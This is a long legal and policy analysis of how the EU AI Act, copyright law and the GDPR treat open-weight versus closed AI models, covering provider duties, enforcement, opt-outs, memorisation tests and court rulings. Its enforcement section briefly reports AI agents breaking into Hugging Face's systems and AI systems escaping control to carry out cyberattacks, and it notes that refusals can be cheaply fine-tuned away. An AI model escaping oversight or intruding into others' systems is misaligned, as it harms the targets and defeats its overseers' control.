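The one-third rule measures the size of a change to a model, which is a poor guide to its danger. Removing a model's refusals can take too little training to make anyone a provider under the rule. The Commission has some room to depart from it, since it calls the figure "indicative" and the underlying question is whether systemic risk has changed significantly. It could argue that a company becomes a provider when it strips the safeguards from a very capable model and sells the result. That argument would be harder to use against a hobbyist, who may not be acting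 commercially, and useless against an uploader nobody can identify.

The original developer is not clearly responsible for the altered copy either. The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model as part of one lifecycle and applies the provider's duties throughout, but says that "different considerations" apply when someone else modifies the model. It makes modifiers responsible for large changes because the original provider could not reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. This implies that the provider of a systemic-risk model should foresee small changes, including those that remove refusals, and allow for them in its assessment. It can do this before publication, but afterwards an altered copy may circulate with no one bearing a provider's duties for the alteration.

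Fine-tuning through an API leaves a smaller gap in responsibility. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. On that view, a closed developer could remain responsible for versions of its model that customers fine-tune on the developer's machines.

A company that builds an altered model into a product may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system. The strictest of these duties cover high-risk uses. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, these rules do little about altered models.

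### Article 55 and continuing control

The provider of a systemic-risk model can show that it meets Article 55 by following the safety and security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. Mistral and OpenAI have both published weights. A provider that does not follow the code has to show that its own measures are adequate, and the European Commission warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and model access.

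An open developer can fulfil the duty to evaluate its model before publication, and it can continue afterwards because it keeps a copy, but what it should test differs from what a closed developer should test. The code requires safeguards to suit the planned release method and withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. An open developer should therefore test what outsiders could make the model do by fine-tuning it, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

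The duty to mitigate systemic risks depends much more on control. ChinaTechNews' *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) quotes the Commission's list of these risks, which includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control. The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate them continuously while the model is in use. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data and teaching the model to refuse, and an open developer can do both before release. Monitoring inputs and outputs requires control of the running service. Staged access also requires control, but only until the developer publishes the weights, and the code mentions delaying publication as one way to stage access.

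Under the code, a provider that finds a model's risk unacceptable may have to withhold, withdraw or recall it, or restrict its availability. Open and closed developers can both withhold a model. But once others have copied an open model, its developer can restrict or withdraw only the copies it distributes itself, and cannot recall the rest.

To report an incident, a provider needs information more than control over its model. The code's deadlines range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to fifteen days for some other harms, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved. A company that runs its model as a service can learn this from logs and customer complaints. The developer of an open model has to rely on public forums and volunteered reports, so some incidents may go unreported because the developer never hears of them.

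The code's security commitment aims to stop unauthorised people from obtaining a model's weights, so it applies only until the developer publishes them. The code also exempts from this commitment any model less capable than at least one model already available for download. A strong open release can therefore relax other developers' security commitments for their closed models, much as it would have relaxed American export controls under the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule.

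It is unclear how the Commission will judge a developer that does everything possible before release and can do little afterwards. Under a lenient reading, early safeguards and clear warnings would be enough, since the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor. Under a strict reading, a developer that cannot keep the risk acceptable without continuing control would be barred from publishing the weights. The Act contains no general ban on open release at any level of capability, but the strict reading could effectively ban it for a particular model. The AI Office has not publicly applied either reading to an open-weight provider.

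### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the first choice, and these powers as a fallback when discussion is not enough.

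The Omnibus kept the basic division between open and closed models. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text with amendments up to 27 July 2026 and marks the passages that the Omnibus changed. It marks none in this article, and the open-source exemption is unchanged.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release. An open developer could answer the question about evaluators as fully as a closed one, but would have much less to say about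 monitoring.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright law. It chose companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions, but did not name them. The copyright and summary duties also bind open-source providers, so these requests could reach developers that are exempt from the rest of the exercise. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine for failing to reply.

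The enforcement made public since then concerns companies best known for closed models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had escaped control. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that a model can fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it publicly.

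By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents and how they had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to make sure the Commission goes beyond information requests and uses evaluations, removal from the market and fines. By early December there was no public report of a fine or market restriction under these powers. Four months is a short time, and the requests may lead to stronger measures, but nobody yet knows how a dispute over open weights would end.

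Limited staff may slow the work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The letter's signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, add that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

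The AI Office can download and evaluate an open model without the developer's cooperation, but the model file does not record how much data the developer used or how long training took. The office may therefore still depend on the developer for the training compute figure that triggers the presumption of systemic risk.

### Providers with no presence in the EU

The Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that sells an app or API access in Europe has business there to lose. A company that only publishes weights may have no customers or assets in the EU, so the Commission could find it hard to collect a fine.

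Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative established in the EU before placing a model on the market, so that the AI Office can contact the representative in the provider's place. A representative that believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the office why. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, argues that representatives can also be fined, which would give them a reason to take the role seriously.

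Under the open-source exemption, providers do not need a representative for models below the systemic-risk level. DeepSeek's R1 would probably qualify, given its MIT licence and estimated training compute. R1 was also released in January 2025, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office has still been watching DeepSeek closely over risks of government surveillance, military use and misuse, according to an internal document described in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*.

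If a foreign provider ignored an order to withdraw an open model, the Commission would need someone else to act. Hugging Face could remove the file, but the Commission does not treat a host as the model's provider, so the duties in Articles 53 to 55 do not apply to it. Proposals to regulate hosts would have to give them duties of their own. Pressure on the foreign company's own service may also have side effects. Christakis and Raj (2026), who studied the measures against DeepSeek, suggest that constraining the company may reinforce Europe's dependence on American AI infrastructure.

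A European company that builds a foreign model into a product and puts that product on the EU market becomes the model's provider if the developer first supplied the model outside the EU and clearly excluded its distribution and use in the EU. If the developer excludes nothing, it remains the provider, even if it is hard to reach. The wording of a foreign licence can therefore determine whether the AI Office has a European company to deal with. A licence that excludes the EU would also probably not count as open-source, so the European company would have to document a model it did not train.

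## Opt-outs and disclosure of training data

The EU AI Act requires even open-source developers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and they can meet both duties as fully as closed developers can. The two differ in how fully they can comply when a publisher or private person asks them to stop using material that a finished model was trained on.

### How an opt-out works

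Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Many developers rely on this exception to train models. Rightsholders can opt out by expressly reserving the use of their works "in an appropriate manner", such as through a machine-readable signal on a website. Developers then need permission to use those works. A separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it.

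Most websites that opt out use robots.txt, a plain text file listing which automated visitors may collect which pages. A site can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay off all its pages with the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /`. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, traced the files of heavily used sites back to 2016 and found that blocks on AI crawlers multiplied from mid-2023.

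A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler whose operator ignores it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that compliance is uneven. A crawler can also give a false name. *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* (2025) finds no US statute that directly imposes copyright liability for ignoring the file. In the EU, a company that mines The New York Times' site for commercial purposes against its robots.txt cannot rely on the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the Copyright Directive.

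Rightsholders also do not always control the robots.txt file of the site that carries their work, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out. A freelance photographer may want to opt out while the magazine that published the pictures does not. If another site reposts an article, the original publisher's file has no effect on the copy.

The copyright chapter of the voluntary EU Code of Practice contains more specific commitments. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories promise to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, to respect paywalls, and to avoid sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers. They must also comply with other machine-readable signals that standards bodies have adopted or that rightsholders widely use. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that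 the chair of the drafting group insisted on robots.txt because it was the only international standard. Slides from the standards body W3C (2025) present two newer protocols, TDMRep and AI-Pref, as candidates for the commitment on other signals. The Commission opened a consultation on the protocols in December 2025, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025).

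The code's commitment on opt-outs covers crawlers run by a signatory or on its behalf. Many developers instead download existing collections, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The code leaves those collections to copyright law. Common Crawl respects robots.txt when it collects a page, but Fan and colleagues explain that it can still hold pages from sites that opted out later. A developer can therefore train a model in 2026 on an article whose publisher opted out in 2024. Signing the code does not settle whether that is lawful, because the chapter states that following it does not amount to complying with copyright law.

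### When a publisher opts out after training

Suppose a developer collects a newspaper's archive in January and in June releases a model trained on it. In September the newspaper blocks all AI crawlers and asks the developer to stop using its articles. The directive does not settle whether a later reservation affects copies made earlier. The code's commitment covers reservations at the time of crawling, so a signatory that checked robots.txt in January has kept it. If the developer wants to respect the request anyway, or a court orders it to, its options depend on whether it has published the weights.

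| Response | Closed provider | Developer of a published model |
|---|---|---|
| Stop collecting the newspaper and delete stored articles | Possible | Possible |
| Block answers that reproduce the articles | For every user at once | Only in a version it runs itself |
| Retrain without the articles | The new model can replace the old one for every user | The new model reaches only people who choose to switch |
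| Retire the model | Ends its use | Ends official downloads, while existing copies keep working |

The closed provider has more options than an open-weight developer, but given what training costs, few would retrain or retire a leading model for a single newspaper. More realistically, the provider can use a filter to stop the model from reproducing long passages, though the model keeps the facts it learned from the articles and can still paraphrase them. With either kind of model, the newspaper will probably have to wait for the next one before a developer leaves its articles out.

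The code calls for developers of both open and closed models to take technical measures against outputs that infringe copyright by reproducing training material. It also calls for signatories to prohibit infringing uses in their terms, though developers of open-source models may instead alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. Open developers cannot control filters on other people's machines, so their technical measures have to be part of the model.

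ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led the development of Apertus, a Swiss open model that has such a measure. A language model normally learns to predict every token in a text from the tokens before it. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they used a variant called the Goldfish objective, which leaves about 2% of tokens out of the predictions that the model learns from. When the model begins to recite a passage, it has to guess the omitted tokens and tends to drift from the original. The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each, and found that the method strongly suppressed word-for-word recall even of the most repeated ones. Every downloaded copy has this protection, although someone could still fine-tune a copy on the newspaper's articles.

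An opt-out may not fully take effect even in a model's next version, because developers often build new versions by training the old weights further. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with the first Apertus models. If a site opts out between two versions, the developer can exclude its pages from the additional data, but the old weights were already trained on them. To be free of those pages, a model would have to be trained from scratch on data that contained neither the pages nor reposted copies of them. This is also true of closed models, but with an open model, other people can also build on the old weights without knowing about the opt-out.

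### Objection and erasure of personal data

A private person can make a similar request under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Developers that train on personal data from the web usually claim a legitimate interest in doing so. Article 21 lets people object to this on grounds relating to their own situation, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, including after a successful objection. These rights belong to the person the data is about, who may be unable to edit the robots.txt of the website where it appears.

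Providers can honour an objection most easily before training. In 2025 Meta told European users that it planned to train on their public posts and offered them an objection form that could keep their posts out of later models. It is less clear what erasure requires after training. *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI*, by ITIF, a think tank that favours permissive rules, lists "untraining" a model as a potential duty under Article 17 and notes that some European regulators think the right to erasure may apply to models trained on scraped data. A model stores statistical patterns across billions of weights, so there is usually no single record to delete.

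Regulators first have to decide whether a model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised in December 2024 that regulators should judge this case by case, based partly on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. It also said that an authority could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model. A developer that has released its weights could erase only its own copies.

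Under the GDPR, an organisation that has made personal data public and has to erase them must take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing them, taking into account the available technology and the cost. The developer of an open model often does not know who those people are. Apertus 1.5 partly addresses this by requiring users to accept an acceptable-use policy before they download it from Hugging Face, after which the project can send them updates. It also has a channel for data-protection requests. A developer could use these contacts to send users a list of names to filter out, but it could not make them apply the list, and the updates would not reach anyone who obtained the model elsewhere.

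A European company that runs an open-weight model and generates statements about people also has its own duties under the GDPR, whether or not it trained the model. A person can ask that company to block false or private information. The GDPR does not cover purely personal or household activities, so it would not apply to someone who runs the same model at home for private use.

Developers can remove some personal data in advance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with neutral markers in most of the Apertus data. They left mathematical and programming data unchanged because the software often mistook other strings in it for personal information. Email addresses and account numbers have a recognisable format, which makes them much easier to remove than a person's name or a description of their illness in an old news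 article. Later objection and erasure still matter for names and descriptions like these.

### What developers must disclose

A publisher or private person who wants to object first needs to know that a developer used their material. The AI Act's training-data summary is meant to help them find out. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets what it calls a common minimal baseline, under which providers must describe their public and private datasets and name the large public ones. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that, for material they collected online, providers must give the names of their crawlers, the collection period and a description of the content.

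They must also list the most relevant web domains, which Pinsent Masons describes as the top 10% by amount of content collected, with a lighter rule for smaller companies. A national newspaper will probably be on such a list, but a local paper or personal blog may not be, even if the developer collected every page. The summary also does not identify individual articles, so a publisher that opted out halfway through the collection period cannot tell which pages the developer took before the opt-out and which after.

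California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including whether the data contain personal information or copyrighted works. Like the EU template, it requires a description of datasets rather than a list of works. The law has no exemption for open-weight models and applies to both free and paid systems. It also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, including by fine-tuning that materially changes its performance. A small company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and offers it to Californians may therefore have to publish a summary there, even if its change is far too small to make it a provider in the EU.

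The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which US Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023, would have directed the Federal Trade Commission to set standards for what developers of large models disclose, including about training data. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out which of their works a developer used. As of August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the TRAIN Act as only introduced.

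The TRAIN Act approach would help a small publisher more than a summary would, because the publisher could find out whether particular works were used in training. It would apply as easily to an American open developer as to a closed one, since the subpoena covers the company's records, which the company still has after publishing the weights. It would be much harder to use against a Chinese developer with no American business.

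### How someone could detect a breach

A publisher can start with its own server logs, which record visits from crawlers that identify themselves accurately. The logs cannot show whether a company later trained on the pages or obtained them from an archive. The public summary may confirm that the developer collected pages from the domain. For stronger evidence, the publisher has to examine the model or the developer's records.

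One test is to give the model the beginning of an article and see whether it reproduces the rest. Fan and colleagues ran this test on 12,800 New York Times articles, using the first 256 tokens of each as the prompt and measuring the longest continuous match between the article and the model's answer. Among Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models, the average rose from 19.5 for the smallest to 31.0 for the largest they tested. The team did not need Alibaba's permission, and the company could not have filtered the answers.

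The results of the same experiment are hard to interpret. Fan and colleagues also trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each. The one trained on data that included opted-out sites scored 23.1. The one trained without those sites matched the articles almost as closely, scoring 21.3, which was higher than the smallest Qwen model. Some overlap arises by chance or from common phrases, and some comes from other websites. The team found republished New York Times text in the data even after removing the sites that had opted out. A long match is good evidence that a model learned a text, but it does not establish where the developer got the text or whether an opt-out applied at the time.

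Open weights also allow more sensitive tests of whether a model was trained on a particular article. A researcher can calculate the probability the model assigns to each word of the article and compare the result with similar articles that could not have been in its training data. Operators of closed services rarely offer enough access for this. They can also change the model between tests, or block recitation with a filter, which protects the publisher's text but hides the evidence that the model learned it. Training methods that reduce recitation, such as the Goldfish objective, also hide this evidence in open models. If a less scrupulous developer used such a method, its model might recite very little of the material the developer had taken without permission.

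A full check requires the training data, which most developers, open and closed, keep private. An open-weight model's file doesn't list the sources it was trained on. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that European regulators lack the means to verify what open-source providers declare about themselves. He wrote in April, before the AI Office gained its power to demand information, but that power still depends on providers answering truthfully.

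The Apertus project identifies every training dataset and publishes the code that prepared the data, which is unusual. Outsiders can check whether the data includes a particular site. They can also repeat the filtering to see whether the team applied the opt-outs correctly, which they could not do with only a summary of the data or tests of the weights.

### What compliance costs in capability

If respecting opt-outs made models much worse, open developers would be under pressure to ignore them, since many compete with companies that can afford to license data. To measure the effect, Fan and colleagues took FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and removed every site whose robots.txt blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which eliminated 8% of the tokens. They then trained two models of the same design on 100 billion tokens each, one using the full collection and the other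 using the filtered one.

Across ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained without the opted-out data averaged 42.8% and the model trained with it averaged 42.5%. Without one of the tests, WinoGrande, the order reverses, but the difference is still slight, at 41.1% and 41.4%. The team also removed data from 1,158 news publishers to simulate a general opt-out by the press, and the average was 42.6%. They suggest that other sites republish or repeat much of what newspapers report.

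The filtered model did worse in some narrower areas, including questions designed to mislead it and facts from tables and lists. The loss was clearest in medicine. In a second experiment, the team took a model trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without opted-out medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public-health and science questions from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding back news or mathematics and science sites had no consistent benefit.

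These models were tiny by current standards, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would lose more. Their first experiment also gave both models the same amount of text, so it tested the effect of losing particular sites, not of having less text overall. A developer that already uses all the good text it can find would face both losses. More publishers may have opted out since January 2025, especially in specialised fields where few other sites carry the same information.

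Apertus shows that a developer can apply the same rule at a much larger scale. Its first version, released in September 2025, has models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues listed the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text, and retrieved the robots.txt files that were still available in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers then, they removed its pages from all crawls back to 2013. This goes further than the Code of Practice, which covers only opt-outs in place at the time of crawling. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones.

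The resulting models were competitive with other fully open models, and on some multilingual tests they beat models whose developers publish only the weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. They report that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, scored 65.9% on RULER, a test of finding information in long documents, at a length of 128,000 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 56.6%, while Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3.5-27B scored 94.9%. The gap with Qwen doesn't show how much compliance affected performance, because the models also differ in training methods, computing power and the rest of their data, and nobody has trained a second Apertus without the opt-outs.

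The project also shows that an open developer can meet these duties even when the EU could not easily compel it to. The team is based in Switzerland, outside the EU, but it published a training summary in the Commission's format and a document on its copyright policy, which it describes as voluntary. It released the weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

How much data a developer loses by honoring opt-outs depends heavily on how it treats sites with no known preference. Apertus counts a site as available if no robots.txt file forbids collection. For version 1.5, the team considered a stricter rule for MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. The rule would have kept only sites that appeared in the team's database of robots.txt files, removing about 96% of the collection. Removing only the sites known to have opted out took away about 2%. For other image collections,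 the team could not apply opt-outs by site because the data recorded where each picture was hosted but not the page it appeared on.

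## Copyright claims and paid licences for training data

A publisher may still be able to sue for copyright infringement if its opt-out came too late or a developer ignored it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. Most of them challenge the copies a developer made to train a model, and the developer can be sued over those copies whether it keeps the weights private or publishes them. If it publishes them, it also matters whether the model file is itself a copy of the works in its training data. If it is, everyone who downloads the file makes another copy, and a rightsholder could sue people who had nothing to do with the training.

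### Opposite answers from London and Munich

Courts in London and Munich ruled on this question a week apart in November 2025. In London, the picture library Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which developed Stable Diffusion, an image generator with downloadable weights. Getty dropped a key claim during the trial because it had no evidence that Stability trained the model in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). This left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies. Getty had to show that Stability had imported the model into the UK or dealt in it there, that the model was both an "article" and an "infringing copy", and that Stability knew or had reason to believe this (IRIS Merlin, 2026).

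Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible file can be an article, but found that Stability's model weights were not an infringing copy because they were the product of patterns learned from the pictures and had never contained a picture. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her conclusion that Stability's copying of pictures during development was "of no relevance".

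The Munich case concerned a closed model. GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. ChatGPT had recited large parts of them in answer to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, meaning that the weights encoded them well enough for the models to reproduce them. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the court's finding that the model gave the successive tokens of the lyrics very high probabilities, often close to 100%.

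In GEMA's case against it, OpenAI relied on the EU's exception for text and data mining. The Munich Regional Court held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes while preparing training data, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping them there no longer serves any analysis (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*).

In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the lyrics, title and style of six well-known songs without describing the tunes. They entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", according to the Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (2026). The court found that Suno's models had memorised the songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable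 for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared a model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the original sound but still counts as a recording.

The London and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* points out that the courts had different evidence. GEMA had shown that the model could output the lyrics. Getty did not try to prove that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, and argued that the law did not require a stored copy. A claimant in London with evidence like GEMA's could still try to show that a model contains a particular work.

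None of these rulings settles the law. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The Suno judgment is not final either.

The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the matter soon. Its first case on generative AI is a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over the Gemini chatbot, which looks up news articles and summarises them. In November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose advice does not bind the judges, recommended that they decline the questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, according to the court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He added that the mining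 exception generally permits training, but *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of his views on these questions as provisional. If the judges follow him, they will rule on the chatbot's answers and leave the status of the weights open.

American courts have not decided whether a model's weights contain copies of the works used to train it. They have rejected a broader claim, made against Stability AI and Meta, that a model is a derivative work simply because it was trained on other works. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to treat a model as containing a copy only if someone can easily extract the work. Lemley has represented Stability AI and Meta in such cases, though he had no clients when their article appeared.

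Some books are easier to extract from a model than others. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They could not extract most books from most models, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including the first Harry Potter novel. Under the approach that Lemley and Cooper expect, the same model file could infringe the copyright in one novel but not another.

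### What each answer means for people who hold the weights

The answer matters most to people who did not train the model.

| Party | If the weights contain no copy | If the weights contain a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that publishes the file | Answers for copies made in training | Also answers for the file and for offering it |
| Host | Has no infringing file to remove | May have to remove the file after a complaint |
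| Company that runs the model | Answers for infringing output, if anything | Also answers for the file on its servers |
| Home user | Answers for infringing output, if anything | Also has a copy, though an exception for private copying may apply |

If Smith is right, a developer can train a model in a country with permissive law and let people in Britain download it. Slaughter and May describe this as the ruling's immediate effect, as long as the weights do not store the works. Lemley and Cooper give the example of a company that downloads Llama 3 to its own server. If the model contains copies of works, the company would be making a new copy even if nobody ever asked the model for an infringing passage. In the United States, the company could still argue fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

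Copyright law may even reach an open-weight model where it does not reach a closed one, because it applies country by country and a closed provider can choose where to keep its weights. In Taylor Wessing's (2026) analysis, if Getty won its appeal, Stability would count as having imported the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion into the UK. The web version would presumably not infringe, because its weights stay on servers abroad.

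The order against OpenAI has a similar limit, because it concerns storage on infrastructure in Germany. Suno can less easily avoid its order by moving its servers, because the court prohibited it from both storing such a model in Germany and offering one there. Suno had kept its model on machines in Germany so that German users would get their songs faster.

A German company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines holds the copy of the model itself, with no foreign provider involved. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI* warns that rightsholders can seek injunctions and damages from businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. The rightsholder would first have to find the company and show that its copy contained the work. Open weights make the second step easier, because the rightsholder can download the same file and test it.

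A developer can reduce the risk for everyone who later downloads its model by preventing memorisation before release. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI*, the ruling confirms that the mining exception covers training that does not lead to memorisation. Removing repeated texts from the training data helps, as does a training method like the one the Apertus team used to suppress recitation.

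Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a provider could comply through filters, licences and retraining, though a filter would leave the memorised lyrics in the weights.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that a user who extracts protected text from a model should bear the main responsibility, and that providers should have a duty to take reasonable precautions such as removing duplicates, filtering and acting on complaints. The proposal would spare hosts and businesses from liability for merely holding a model's weights. It would also leave rightsholders to pursue individual users, whom they may be unable to identify.

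### Suits against developers of open models

Publishing a model's weights does not protect its developer from a copyright claim. Thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the training was fair use, but emphasised that the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Other authors could bring better evidence. Novelists have also sued Databricks over its downloadable MPT models. The automotive photography company Evox Productions has sued Stability AI and Runway over at least 100,000 pictures of cars, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

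American copyright law on AI training is still unsettled for both open and closed developers. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from its competitor Westlaw (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training*, 2026). Ross had built a direct substitute for Westlaw, so the ruling may not apply to a general-purpose model.

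A rightsholder will usually sue the developer first, because the developer made the training copies and has the records. Meta can pay a large award, but a university project may not have the money, and a rightsholder who wins in an American court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer.

Someone who runs a model built by others can also be sued if the model's answers infringe copyright. Szpunar would hold the provider of an online chatbot responsible when infringing use of articles is inherent in its business or when it has not taken credible and effective measures against such use. If an inference provider offered a news chatbot based on downloaded weights, that reasoning would suggest the inference provider is responsible, because it would be the one retrieving the articles and delivering the answers, and it could add a filter.

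### What a court can order

Courts can award damages, prohibit further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. In the United States, a rightsholder who registered a work in time can claim statutory damages without proving a loss. These damages are usually between $750 and $30,000 per work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The Munich court declared Suno liable for damages and ordered it to disclose the income it had earned from the infringements. Suno faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it breaches the court's prohibitions.

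The largest known payment in an AI copyright case came from Anthropic, a closed developer. It had downloaded more than seven million pirated books from two online libraries and had also bought and scanned printed books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 480,000 titles, roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

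Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files and the copies it had made from them, but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model. The payment settled claims about what the company had already done with the books. It did not include a licence for future training, and authors can still sue if a Claude model reproduces their work.

The same settlement would have worked against an open developer. The pirated files would have been on the developer's own computers, and publishing the weights would not have put those files beyond a court's reach. Publication also doesn't affect damages, as long as the developer can pay. But if a court found that the weights themselves infringed, an order to destroy them would achieve much less against an open developer, because other people would already have copies.

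US regulators have already forced companies to delete models in cases outside copyright. The Federal Trade Commission accused the photo app Everalbum of misleading users about facial recognition. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the models it had developed with users' photos. Deletion could end the models' use because Everalbum controlled them.

German law lets a rightsholder demand that an infringer recall copies from distribution channels, unless that would be disproportionate. But the infringer can destroy only the copies it owns or possesses. An American injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the defendant, but not an unconnected person who has already downloaded the model file. The rightsholder would have to sue that person separately.

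A developer may accomplish little by deleting its own model. In August 2024, Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, including the widely used Stable Diffusion 1.5, without a public explanation. Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained available on the site because other people uploaded copies. A court order could have required Hugging Face to remove those copies too, which would have made the model harder to find.

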